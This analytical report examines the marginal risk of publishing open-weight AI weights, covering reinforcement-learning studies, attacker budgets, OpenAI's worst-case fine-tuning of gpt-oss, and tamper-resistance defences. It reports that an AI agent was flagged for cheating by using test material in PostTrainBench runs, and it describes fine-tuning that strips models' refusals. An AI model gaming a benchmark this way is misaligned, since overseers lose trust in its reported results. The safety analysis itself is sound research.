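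Several later studies using mathematics problems support Yue and colleagues' findings, at least for ordinary amounts of training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the base model could solve, within 64 tries, all 29 problems that the model had got right only after training. Longer training did modestly improve reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 tries and its trained version solved 19, though the engineers did not test a much longer training recipe that others claim does more. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that a small model's internal representation of arithmetic mistakes barely changed during training.

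These problems each require a single piece of reasoning, whereas an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. Yue and colleagues suggested that training through such repeated interaction might get past the limit they had found.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning does not add agency comes from *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which compared 14 base models with their published post-trained versions on three tests of tool use. The base models had light scaffolding, consisting of a simple prompt and software that tolerated badly formatted tool calls. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Gemma 4 31B completed over 85 percent of the tasks at least once in 128 tries, while the post-trained version completed 56 percent. The base model needed only about three tries to catch up. Post-training raised the share of tasks the model always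 completed from 0 to 26 percent, but also raised the share it always failed from 12 to 44 percent.

This finding is uncomfortable for a releaser because a model fresh from pretraining may already have fairly strong agentic abilities. But the finding is limited, since Oh and colleagues studied general post-training, which includes much besides reinforcement learning, and switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning. Their tests are also basic compared with tasks that take an agent hours.

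Studies that train agents on particular tasks more often find new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Given 64 tries, the original model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained one 81, gaining five and losing one. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training problems lowered the score to 73. Chance could explain much of the gain from reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the original and reinforcement-trained models each solved three problems that the other did not.

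*KARL* (2026), on agents trained to find and use information, also reports better results at every number of tries, including successes on prompts that the model had never solved before. Cursor found that Composer's best result out of several tries improved during training, along with its average.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of tries grew. To find out why, the researchers put both versions of a model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained version chose the better action in only 47 percent of situations in a coding task and 43 percent in a navigation game. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67 and 66 percent. Continuing from the same mistake,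 the trained version completed the coding task 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.9 percent for the base model. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, the trained version's advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

They also measured how probable the trained agent's behaviour was for the base model. Its individual actions were almost as likely as the base model's own, but a typical complete successful run was about e^228 times as probable for the trained model as for the base model. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability, because it is for one exact sequence of words, and the base model might reach the same result with different words.

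Extra attempts may not make up for a low success rate at each step, because errors compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake. It will finish about once in 70,000 attempts, so 128 attempts give it only a 0.2 percent chance of finishing at least once. If training raises the success rate per step to 98 percent, the model will finish 36 percent of the time. It could already do every step before training, but the whole task was practically out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view of reasoning, in which training on simple sub-tasks makes new combinations of them possible.

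On this account, reinforcement learning mostly brings out individual steps the base model can already take and creates the ability to complete long sequences of them. That would explain why base models do so well on short tests when given many tries. It also fits the finding that training helped Zhu's agents most after errors and late in a run. But the evidence comes mainly from small models, and nobody has made the same step-by-step comparison for a model like GLM-5.3.

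### What follows for a developer who publishes weights

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, a dangerous ability that appears in a derivative model was already in the released weights. Someone with scaffolding, patience and a way to recognise success could have used it without training the model further. The developer could also have tested for it before release by giving the base model many tries.

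The later training can still add risk. A person searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can make 128 attempts and keep the one that works, but someone breaking into a live network may set off an alarm on the first failure. In the second case, raising the chance of success per attempt from 2 to 60 percent increases the risk thirtyfold, even though the base model could already succeed occasionally. Repeated attempts also take computing time, and someone has to check the results.

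If reinforcement learning creates abilities, testing the base model will understate what others can make from it, however many tries it gets. Harm done with a derivative counts towards the marginal risk if nobody could have made the derivative without the release, even if, as the developer might argue, whoever did the training is to blame.

Adding agency through reinforcement learning also provides an argument for release. The more of an agent's ability comes from this training, the less the choice of base model matters, and a trainer with good task environments might get a similar agent from another open model. However, Cursor's experiment with the Qwen models suggests that the base model still matters, because the same reinforcement learning produced better results from models that were better predictors.

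### What a third party needs

The four main requirements are computing power, task environments, training software and the skill to use them. The computing power needed depends most on the size of the model and the breadth of the training. Prime Intellect used a cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips for two months to develop INTELLECT-3, including trial runs. The reinforcement learning itself used 60 machines with eight chips each. Of these machines, 44 generated the model's attempts at tasks and 16 updated its weights.

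Prime Intellect gives no cost in dollars, but a rough estimate can be made from the 737,000 or so chip-hours needed to run 512 chips day and night for 60 days. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, assume that the H100, an earlier chip, rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour. At that price the run would cost about $1.8 million to $2.2 million, excluding salaries. The cost on H200s would probably be somewhat higher. Many companies and some criminal groups could afford this, though most individuals could not. It is also far less than the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, although GLM-4.5-Air is much smaller than such a system.

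Training for a narrow purpose can be far cheaper. Rank and colleagues improved models of up to 4 billion parameters on single tests for no more than about $30 each in chip rental. By contrast, Cursor used chips in three regions for its work on a trillion-parameter model. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, shows 410,074 downloads in a month but only three fine-tuned versions. People need not publish what they train, but very few downloaders seem to retrain a model of that size.

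Better software has reduced the amount of hardware needed. Senghaas and colleagues updated the weights on the chips that generate attempts while attempts were still running, instead of waiting for the slowest attempt to finish. This cut the time for each training step by more than half, and Prime Intellect has published the code. Rank and colleagues give a single rental price, so their figures do not show how quickly hardware is getting cheaper. Longer tasks cost more to train on, because the model uses more computing power on each attempt before it receives any reward.

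Task environments used to be a serious obstacle, since each one needs a working copy of the software and an automatic way to score the result. By late 2025 developers had published more than 500 on Prime Intellect's public Environments Hub, including environments for web browsing, general computer use and AI research. The company prepared more than 20,000 packaged code repositories for software repair alone. AI agents can now help build environments too. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used agents to turn published research and existing tests into 281 tasks for training AI systems to train other models.

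Reinforcement fine-tuning can more easily train a model for hacking than for biological weapons work, because a program can check within seconds whether a software attack works, while checking whether a biological protocol works requires a laboratory.

Training software is now free. Prime Intellect published the whole system it used to train INTELLECT-3, and that system runs on anything from one machine to thousands of chips. Prime Intellect says it wants to narrow the gap between the leading companies and everyone else.

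The skill needed to run reinforcement learning remains scarcer. Senghaas and colleagues found that the software generating attempts and the software updating the weights could assign different probabilities to the same words, even with identical weights, and that this could crash a run after several days. At Cursor, a shortcut in low-precision arithmetic made training fail after about a hundred steps. Cursor also had to adjust the rewards when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the command line. Anyone can copy the published fixes, but recognising the problems they solve takes experience.

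### AI agents that do the training

AI agents may soon supply much of that experience, and Rank and colleagues built PostTrainBench to measure how well they can. Each agent gets a small base model, a test to improve it on, one H100 chip and ten hours. It may use the internet but receives no training data or starter code. The benchmark combines four base models with seven tests, which cover areas including mathematics, programming, medical advice and the use of software functions.

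In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a base model from Google's Gemma 3 family at writing Python. Its first training attempt timed out after almost six hours. It cut the dataset to a tenth of its size, trained again and tracked down a missing file that prevented the model from loading. With under an hour left, it trained once more on a slightly larger dataset. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent. The agent's fees were $4.62, not including the chip rental.

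Without training, the base models averaged 7.5 on the benchmark. In the original March 2026 study, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2, compared with 51.1 for the versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months before the study, reached only 9.9. Agents could already beat the developers on narrow targets. One agent trained a Gemma model to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version.

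These scores are weaker evidence about agency than they may seem. Showing the base models a few examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1, so much of the improvement came from learning to answer in the right format. The agents also relied almost entirely on supervised fine-tuning. Only those based on Claude used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 3 percent of tasks. Some agents also cheated. An automated judge flagged Opus 4.6 for using test material in 12 of 84 runs, although flagged runs receive no credit. PostTrainBench measures how far AI can automate post-training in general, and it includes little of the long-horizon reinforcement learning that would matter most for adding agency.

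Scores have nevertheless kept rising. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 for the best agent. Gao and colleagues list later scores of 33.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0 for the open-weight Kimi K3, from a revised benchmark designed to resist cheating. Z.ai, using its own test set-up, reports 39.8 for GLM-5.3 and 31.7 for GLM-5.2. Exact comparisons are unreliable because the versions and set-ups differ, but the best open-weight models are clearly among the stronger ones at this work.

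Smaller open models can learn to carry out post-training too. Gao and colleagues recorded stronger models doing it, kept the 324 best sessions, and fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, about level with the much larger GLM-5.2 in the same set-up. However, the researchers gave the agents written guidance and suitable datasets to help them.

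As open-weight models improve, a person who lacks the skill to retrain a model could download one to do part of the retraining, and no provider could refuse the request.

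## Judging a release by the models that can be made from it

People who download an open-weight model don't have to run the version its developer tested. Cursor's customers, for example, use Composer 2, which Cursor built from Kimi K2.5. The first premise of the marginal-risk argument is that the assessment covers what people will run, so a developer who relies on the argument has to consider every model others could make from the weights. What they could make depends on who they are, what they can spend and how long they have.

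### The set of derivative models

Let D(a, b, t) be the set of models that an actor of type a could get from the released weights by date t, for a cost of at most b. The type covers the actor's skill, equipment and access to data. The set includes the published model itself and any derivative that somebody else makes and shares. Let X be the set of models the same actor could have by that date, for the same cost, without the release. If H(m) is the expected harm when the actor has model m, the marginal risk is

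M(a, b, t) = max H(m) over D ∪ X − max H(m) over X.

The first term is the worst expected harm from anything available after the release, and the second is the worst expected harm from anything that would have been available without it.

A like-for-like comparison of a new model with an existing one has to include the models that could be made from each. Suppose the most dangerous existing model has an expected harm of 10 units a year and the new model has 6 as published. Comparing only these versions shows no marginal risk. But if a capable team could use $1 million of training to raise the new model's expected harm to 13 or the existing model's to 12, the release adds 1 unit a year at that budget. Comparing the modified new model with the unmodified existing one would overstate the increase as 3.

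The formula is greatly simplified. It can't fall below zero, because an attacker can ignore a model worse than the one they have, so any harm that defenders prevent must be counted separately. It also considers one model at a time, although attackers can combine them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, in which case part of the harm would come through a model outside D.

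The formula also assumes that somebody makes and uses the most dangerous model in the set. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, asks developers to assess this "upper envelope" and to consider the whole distribution of variants that people might make. The distribution would be more informative, but a developer would have to estimate how likely each variant is.

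The set keeps growing after release, although the weights stay the same. Computing gets cheaper, researchers find better training methods, and other developers publish task environments and software. If the cost of a given improvement halves every year, someone with $1 million can buy three years after release what would have cost $8 million on release day. Each published derivative also gives the next person a better starting point. Almost nothing leaves the set, because copies persist. The set X grows as well, so the marginal risk may still fall, but a test on release day can't establish which set will grow faster.

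People with few resources gain most from what others share. The framework divides actors into four tiers: ordinary users, who run the models they find; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams, who can retrain a whole model and build agents around it; and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. Ordinary users can't do any training, but they can download a derivative once a professional team publishes it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, reported about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Long-horizon agents could spread the same way.

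### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI has made the main attempt to measure the worst model in such a set. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version to make it as dangerous as they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and millions of dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further.

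Wallace and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could bring the model to the level that OpenAI calls High in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For each domain, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train the model with suitable tools, and they also trained it to stop refusing requests. They never released the tuned models. OpenAI had already rated its closed model o3 below High in both domains, while treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

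The biology evaluation compared the tuned model with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It used four of OpenAI's own tests and, for some of the models, four more run with help from the nonprofit SecureBio. The cybersecurity evaluation compared the tuned model only with o3.

| Test | What it covers | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
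|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing mistakes in unpublished procedures | Lower | Significantly higher |
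| SecureBio tests, on average | Pathogens, virology and laboratory biology | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking exercises | Breaking into deliberately flawed software | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks | Chaining many steps into a full intrusion | Both 0 without hints | No comparison |

Training improved gpt-oss's biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable, especially with a web browser. Training helped much less with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking exercises, and browsing turned up useful information only 4 percent of the time. After training on 264 easier exercises, the model did slightly better on the professional ones, but the gain was within the margin of error.

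Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of getting more out of the model, including imitation of a stronger one, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional exercises. Needing that many attempts would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

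OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the tuned model did not reach High in either domain. OpenAI also reports in its gpt-oss model card that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, with no extra tuning, came close to the tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a little biological capability, but judged that it would not significantly advance what open models could do. The version of their paper published at ICLR in 2026 describes the net new harm as limited.

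The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) reviewed the methods before release, under a nondisclosure agreement, and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reports adopting nine. In METR's view, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six most urgent, including training on biology data closer to the test material and stating the imagined attacker's resources. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how far below High the tuned model fell.

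### Errors in both directions

Wallace and colleagues did not tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, and they acknowledge that this underestimates those models' worst-case capabilities. This makes the second term in the formula too small and so overstates what gpt-oss adds, which favors caution in a release decision. If an untuned rival already matches the tuned gpt-oss, a tuned rival would probably match or beat it. This reasoning doesn't apply to TroubleshootingBench, where no rival came close enough to the tuned gpt-oss. Tuning the rivals might have closed that gap, although the original gpt-oss was also ahead of them there.

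Their use of o3 could bias the result the other way. For biology, they used a non-public version trained not to refuse, to estimate what an attacker might get from the public version by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. If OpenAI's monitoring would have stopped some of those attempts, this method overstates how dangerous existing models were in practice and therefore understates the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

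The missing comparisons in cybersecurity matter more for the question of agency, because hacking depends more on carrying out long chains of actions than answering biology questions does. The researchers tested no other open model at hacking, so their finding that gpt-oss adds little to what open models can do is based on the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues used the training methods of mid-2025, and they list several ways their tests might have fallen short of the true worst case. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their agents used basic tools, without the more elaborate scaffolding that had raised scores elsewhere. They also did no further pretraining, which might have restored some of the knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. A later attacker could improve on each of these points using the same weights.

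In biology, such an attacker might not have needed to improve much. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, since it had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The tuned gpt-oss was about level with o3 on the SecureBio tests. OpenAI's finding that the tuned model was just below o3 could therefore go out of date quickly, even if it was right at the time.

In the hacking tests, the tuned model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a little more training on hacking exercises made little difference, because they note that gpt-oss had already had extensive training in general agentic skills. But later projects used reinforcement learning on long tasks to improve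 skills such as managing time and recovering from mistakes. Someone who trained the model on long software projects might have improved its hacking more than OpenAI did by training it on hacking.

A company could do that training for commercial reasons and publish the result, which an attacker could then adapt cheaply. METR gives the similar example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model excluded such cases, and OpenAI did not ask METR to assess them. Since a low-budget attacker could also obtain those derivatives, the study may have measured a smaller set of models than the one that matters.

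OpenAI also tracks a third risk, AI that improves AI. Wallace and colleagues left it out because they judged that models were far from High and that incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise these agentic capabilities by much. Later evidence makes the assumption about fine-tuning a poor general rule. Post-training alone gave GLM-5.3 six times its predecessor's score on hard command-line tasks, and Gao and colleagues more than doubled a small Qwen model's score at training other models. Neither result proves the prediction wrong for gpt-oss, since Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3 was hardly incremental and Gao's team gave its model a lot of help.

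OpenAI expected only targeted gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss because the model had already been through so much reinforcement learning. A predictor-like model fresh from pretraining has had none, so an outsider's fine-tuning may add much more. The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence that a developer can safely ignore fine-tuning when it publishes a base model.

### Naming the attacker and testing again

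Few other developers have tried anything like OpenAI's test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported trying malicious fine-tuning before release. In their May 2026 review for RAND, Paskov and colleagues argue that developers' evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, don't match the risks of open weights. They propose four standards of "proportional evaluation" for open weights, and only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four. The mismatch probably matters more for large models. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between versions with and without safeguards widens as models get bigger.

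A developer who wants to test derivatives still has to choose which ones. Casper and colleagues list four unsolved problems: building trustworthy tests, choosing which kinds of modification to include, finding out which attacks and defences are worth trying, and dealing with the thousands of modified models already in circulation. The results of a single fine-tuning attack can depend on the data, the algorithm and how fast the model learns. A developer who tries only one badly chosen attack may wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

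Researchers also measure the effort behind an attack in different units, including training steps, tokens and computing power. The cost in money is often more informative, because a large number of steps can make an attack seem harder than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

A budget is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker who has it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they described attackers very differently. Magic, a coding company, was unusually specific and described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and four described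 no attacker for biological or cyber threats. Most of the companies with detailed descriptions make closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little of this kind, although they can't change their safeguards after release.

Zhang proposes that developers describe an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before running any tests. Medical researchers publish the plan of a trial before they collect data for a similar reason, since this makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Developers would then use the description to set details of the test, such as whether to allow a model 5 attempts at a problem or 100.

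The set of possible derivatives also depends considerably on the actor's budget. In earlier work on the theft of model weights, RAND described one type of attacker as a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. That person could afford hundreds of small training runs like those in PostTrainBench, which cost about $30 each, but not a project on the scale of INTELLECT-3, which used roughly $2 million worth of computing. A developer could report the worst case separately for several budgets. The lowest-budget case would have to include any models that better-funded actors are likely to publish.

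These estimates need updating as methods improve. Under the framework, developers should repeat the relevant tests after any significant change to a model's data, architecture, post-training, tools or agentic abilities, and whenever they change how they release it. Weights that are already public need retesting too, because outsiders can use a new training method on an old model. If a published model turns out to be too dangerous, the response under the framework must come from the wider ecosystem, including hosting platforms. Retesting can also inform the decision about the next release.

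Most later findings come too late to prevent a release, so the developer has a reason to build in a margin at the start. If costs halve every year, the developer would need to spend $4 million on testing now to match what an attacker could do with $1 million in two years. But a larger budget can't account for training methods that nobody has invented yet. The framework therefore treats an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

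### Can a developer make the set smaller?

A developer might instead try to prevent dangerous models from being made from its release. Casper and colleagues describe sixteen open technical problems in managing the risks of open weights. These concern how to test a model, what data to train it on, how to make it resist later modification, how to release it in stages and how to trace the models derived from it. They do not expect any defence to be absolute, because people with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards. A good defence increases the amount of data and training needed to make a dangerous derivative.

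Filtering the training data has produced some of the best results. If a model never learns about a dangerous subject, later training must teach it from the beginning rather than reactivate existing knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and others, whose filter used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The filter greatly reduced the model's knowledge of biological threats, and the model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. The filter also removed many harmless documents. In his 2025 talk, Casper estimated that choosing data carefully had improved resistance about tenfold.

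OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After similar further training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, which may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues think the mixed results suggest that the details of filtering matter, and complain that developers often publish too few of those details to allow comparison.

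Agency weakens this defence because a model that can search the web doesn't need to have learned the subject beforehand. O'Brien's team found that its filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer. A filtered model might still search badly, as people do in fields they don't know, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

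Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing agency itself. A filter can recognise documents about a topic such as biological weapons, but accounts of cooking or car repair, as well as computer code, can teach a model to persist and recover from mistakes. Hacking falls in between, since the knowledge that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the owner fix it. Casper and colleagues list such intertwined abilities among the cases where nobody knows how well filtering can work.

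Some researchers try to build resistance into a trained model, so that further training either fails to bring out the dangerous ability or damages the model. Developers of these methods often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by other teams, the best methods have held for only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Those that last longer tend to make the model worse at everything else. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), a more theoretical paper, argues that removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will resist tampering.

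Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, and it is unclear how it carries over to reinforcement fine-tuning. Step counts aren't comparable between the two, because a supervised step uses a batch of finished examples, while a reinforcement learning step may draw on hundreds of long attempts. Senghaas and colleagues trained their small web-research agent with only 122 reinforcement learning steps.

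A defence might hold up better against reinforcement learning if it pushed a model's success rate at a task to zero, because reinforcement learning alone would then have no successes to build on. But trainers commonly train a model on worked examples first, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-3, and a few successes may be enough for reinforcement learning to start working. Researchers would need to test a defence against both kinds of training together to know whether it works against a realistic attacker.

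Even a successful defence of this kind would cause problems if it were used to block training for agency. Existing methods try to block training on a narrow subject, whereas training a model to finish long tasks is an ordinary commercial use of open weights. A defence that prevented it would also have stopped Cursor from building Composer 2. The freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons for publishing weights. Wallace and colleagues suggest that future open releases may need methods that stop people from tuning a model towards certain tasks. This would preserve more of that freedom, but a long-horizon agent trained on permitted tasks might still apply the same skills to forbidden ones.

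Withholding the base checkpoint, the version before the developer's post-training, is a simpler measure. It would have prevented Prime Intellect from building INTELLECT-3 the way it did. The base checkpoint may also be more useful to a trainer than its scores indicate. Oh and colleagues found that, given many tries, some base models completed tasks that their post-trained versions never did. But a post-trained model can also be improved, as Cursor did with one that Moonshot had already trained to act as an agent. Neither Prime Intellect nor Cursor tried both starting points, so their projects don't show how much harder the work would have been from the other one.

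Withholding the base checkpoint also changes who can get an agent. If a developer publishes only the base, ordinary users have to wait for a skilled team to train an agent and share it. If it publishes only the finished agent, ordinary users can use it immediately, but skilled teams lose a flexible starting point. Publishing the agent instead of the base also shifts some of the risk from later training to the published model, where the developer can at least measure it before release.

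Developers also have more experimental options. Researchers have tried separating selected abilities into modules during pretraining so that developers can omit them from the release, but according to the framework, this has succeeded only at small scale. Developers can also publish most of a model and keep some layers on their own servers. However, attackers can often reconstruct a small missing portion, and constant communication with the servers slows the model. Casper and colleagues regard such partial releases as a possible stage before full publication.

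Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights once its safety evaluations were complete. A delay like this gives the developer time to find out what others could make from the model, and to change its mind, while the weights are still private.

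## Which baseline to compare against

The second premise of the marginal-risk argument is that the developer has chosen the right baseline. There are at least six candidates, and two evaluators who agree on what a model and its derivatives can do may still report very different marginal risks if they choose different baselines.

### Six comparisons

A pre-AI baseline describes a world without modern AI systems, so comparing against it shows how much harm AI has made possible altogether. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses this kind of baseline. It estimates each step of an attack as if nobody had a language model, drawing on past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much a model adds. The cut-off date varies. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Chen and Alaga, gives 2023-level technology as its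 example. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), compares biological and chemical dangers with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assumes access to the best AI models of 2023, which already included GPT-4.

A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models that people can already get. Supporters of open release tend to rely on it because it estimates what one more release would add. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include a company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If a developer counts its own earlier releases, its next one looks safer.

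Developers can also compare a new model with their own previous one. This is easy because they have full access to both, and it helps them judge whether an old safety assessment still applies. Anthropic uses such a comparison to decide when a new model needs a published risk analysis between its regular reports. But comparing with the previous model is a poor guide to whether to publish weights. If that model was closed, attackers never had its weights, and if it was open, a better open model may have appeared since.

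A company can compare its model with a competitor's to judge whether its own safeguards still achieve anything when the competitor's are weaker. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) find this an unusual way to reason about safety. They doubt that an aircraft manufacturer could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art.

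Such a comparison also requires good information about the competitor's model. A company might overestimate the model by trusting its publicity, or underestimate safeguards that the competitor keeps secret. Williams and colleagues note that companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. A competitor's model is easier to assess if its weights are open, because anyone can download and test it.

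The alternative to publishing weights is often to sell access to the same model through a monitored service. Comparing the two isolates the effect of openness and matches the choice many developers face. Both Kapoor and colleagues' framework and Commey's model allow this comparison. OpenAI treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a change that can make its earlier safety reports out of date.

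In a like-for-like comparison, the evaluator gives the new model and its rivals the same fine-tuning effort and tools. The evaluator can combine this with a post-AI or competitor baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) observes that improvements in AI increasingly come from work done after initial training, so like-for-like comparison has become more important.

### One release, four results

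In an invented example, attackers cause 10 units of expected harm a year without AI. With today's best open model as released, they cause 14. If they spend a fixed budget on reinforcement fine-tuning to make that model a more capable agent, they cause 22. A developer now plans to release a new open model, which would allow 13 units as released and 27 after fine-tuning on the same budget.

Attackers can keep whichever model is more useful to them, so a worse one adds nothing. Depending on the comparison, the marginal risk of the new release is any of the following:

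| Comparison | Calculation | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both models as distributed | 14 − 14 | 0 |
| Both models after the same tuning | 27 − 22 | 5 |
| New model tuned, existing model as distributed | 27 − 14 | 13 |
| New model tuned, compared with no AI | 27 − 10 | 17 |

The result of 0 is right for attackers who can't train a model and will never obtain one that someone else has trained. It is misleading for anyone else because it omits the training that makes the new model more dangerous than the old one. A developer could test both published models carefully, report the result honestly, and still miss the whole increase in risk.

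The result of 13, by contrast, is too high because it includes 8 units of harm that attackers could already cause by training the existing model. It would be correct only if people would train the new model but would never have trained the old one. For instance, programmers might build agents from a popular new release after ignoring an older model with similar potential. An evaluator who expects this should give evidence, such as the number of agents people have built from each model.

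The figure of 17 accurately measures how much AI has added in total, but it overstates what this developer would add. Of the 17 units, 4 come from the existing model as distributed, 8 from training that model and 5 from the new release. Withholding the new model would prevent only those 5, so 5 is the best of the four estimates for deciding whether to publish, at least for attackers with that budget.

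Tuning both models also cancels out some errors. Suppose the evaluators' training method is slightly outdated, and a better one would raise each model's measured harm by 3 units. The true figures would be 30 and 25, and the difference would still be 5. If the evaluators had tuned only the new model, the result would have been off by the full 3 units, at 13 instead of 16.

All four results assume that the developer would otherwise keep the model private. Suppose it would instead offer the model through a monitored service, and attackers would evade the monitoring often enough to raise expected harm from 22 to 24. Publishing the weights would then add 3 units instead of 5, because the service would already have added 2. A badly monitored service thus makes open release look better without making anyone safer. A developer using this baseline should also report how much harm the service itself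 adds.

### How small increases add up

Now suppose that developers publish twelve models in succession, and each raises expected harm by 5 percent over the level left by the previous one. Starting from 10 units, the total becomes

10 × 1.05¹² ≈ 18,

an increase of about 80 percent. The twelfth release adds less than one unit, and its developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of 5 percent. If evaluators had kept comparing the total with the original 10 units, they would have seen it pass a 50 percent increase at the ninth release.

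Chen and Alaga's main worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines is that each model may appear only slightly more dangerous than what came before, while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the story of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes static historical standards from assessments of the risk a model adds. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum has itself warned that the way companies use marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

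A limit on each step also gives developers a reason to take smaller steps. If a rule forbids any release that adds more than 5 percent to the existing risk, a company whose new model would add 10 percent can first publish an intermediate version that adds 4.9 percent, then the full model, which adds another 4.9 percent. The total still rises by 10 percent. A limit on how much each company may add in a given period would prevent this, but it would not control the total if there were many companies. Ten companies that each added 1 percent a month would more than triple the original risk within a year.

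The increase can also be sudden. If companies set their safeguards by comparison with competitors, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom," in which one company weakening its safeguards could lead many others to do so at about the same time, especially if they fear losing customers.

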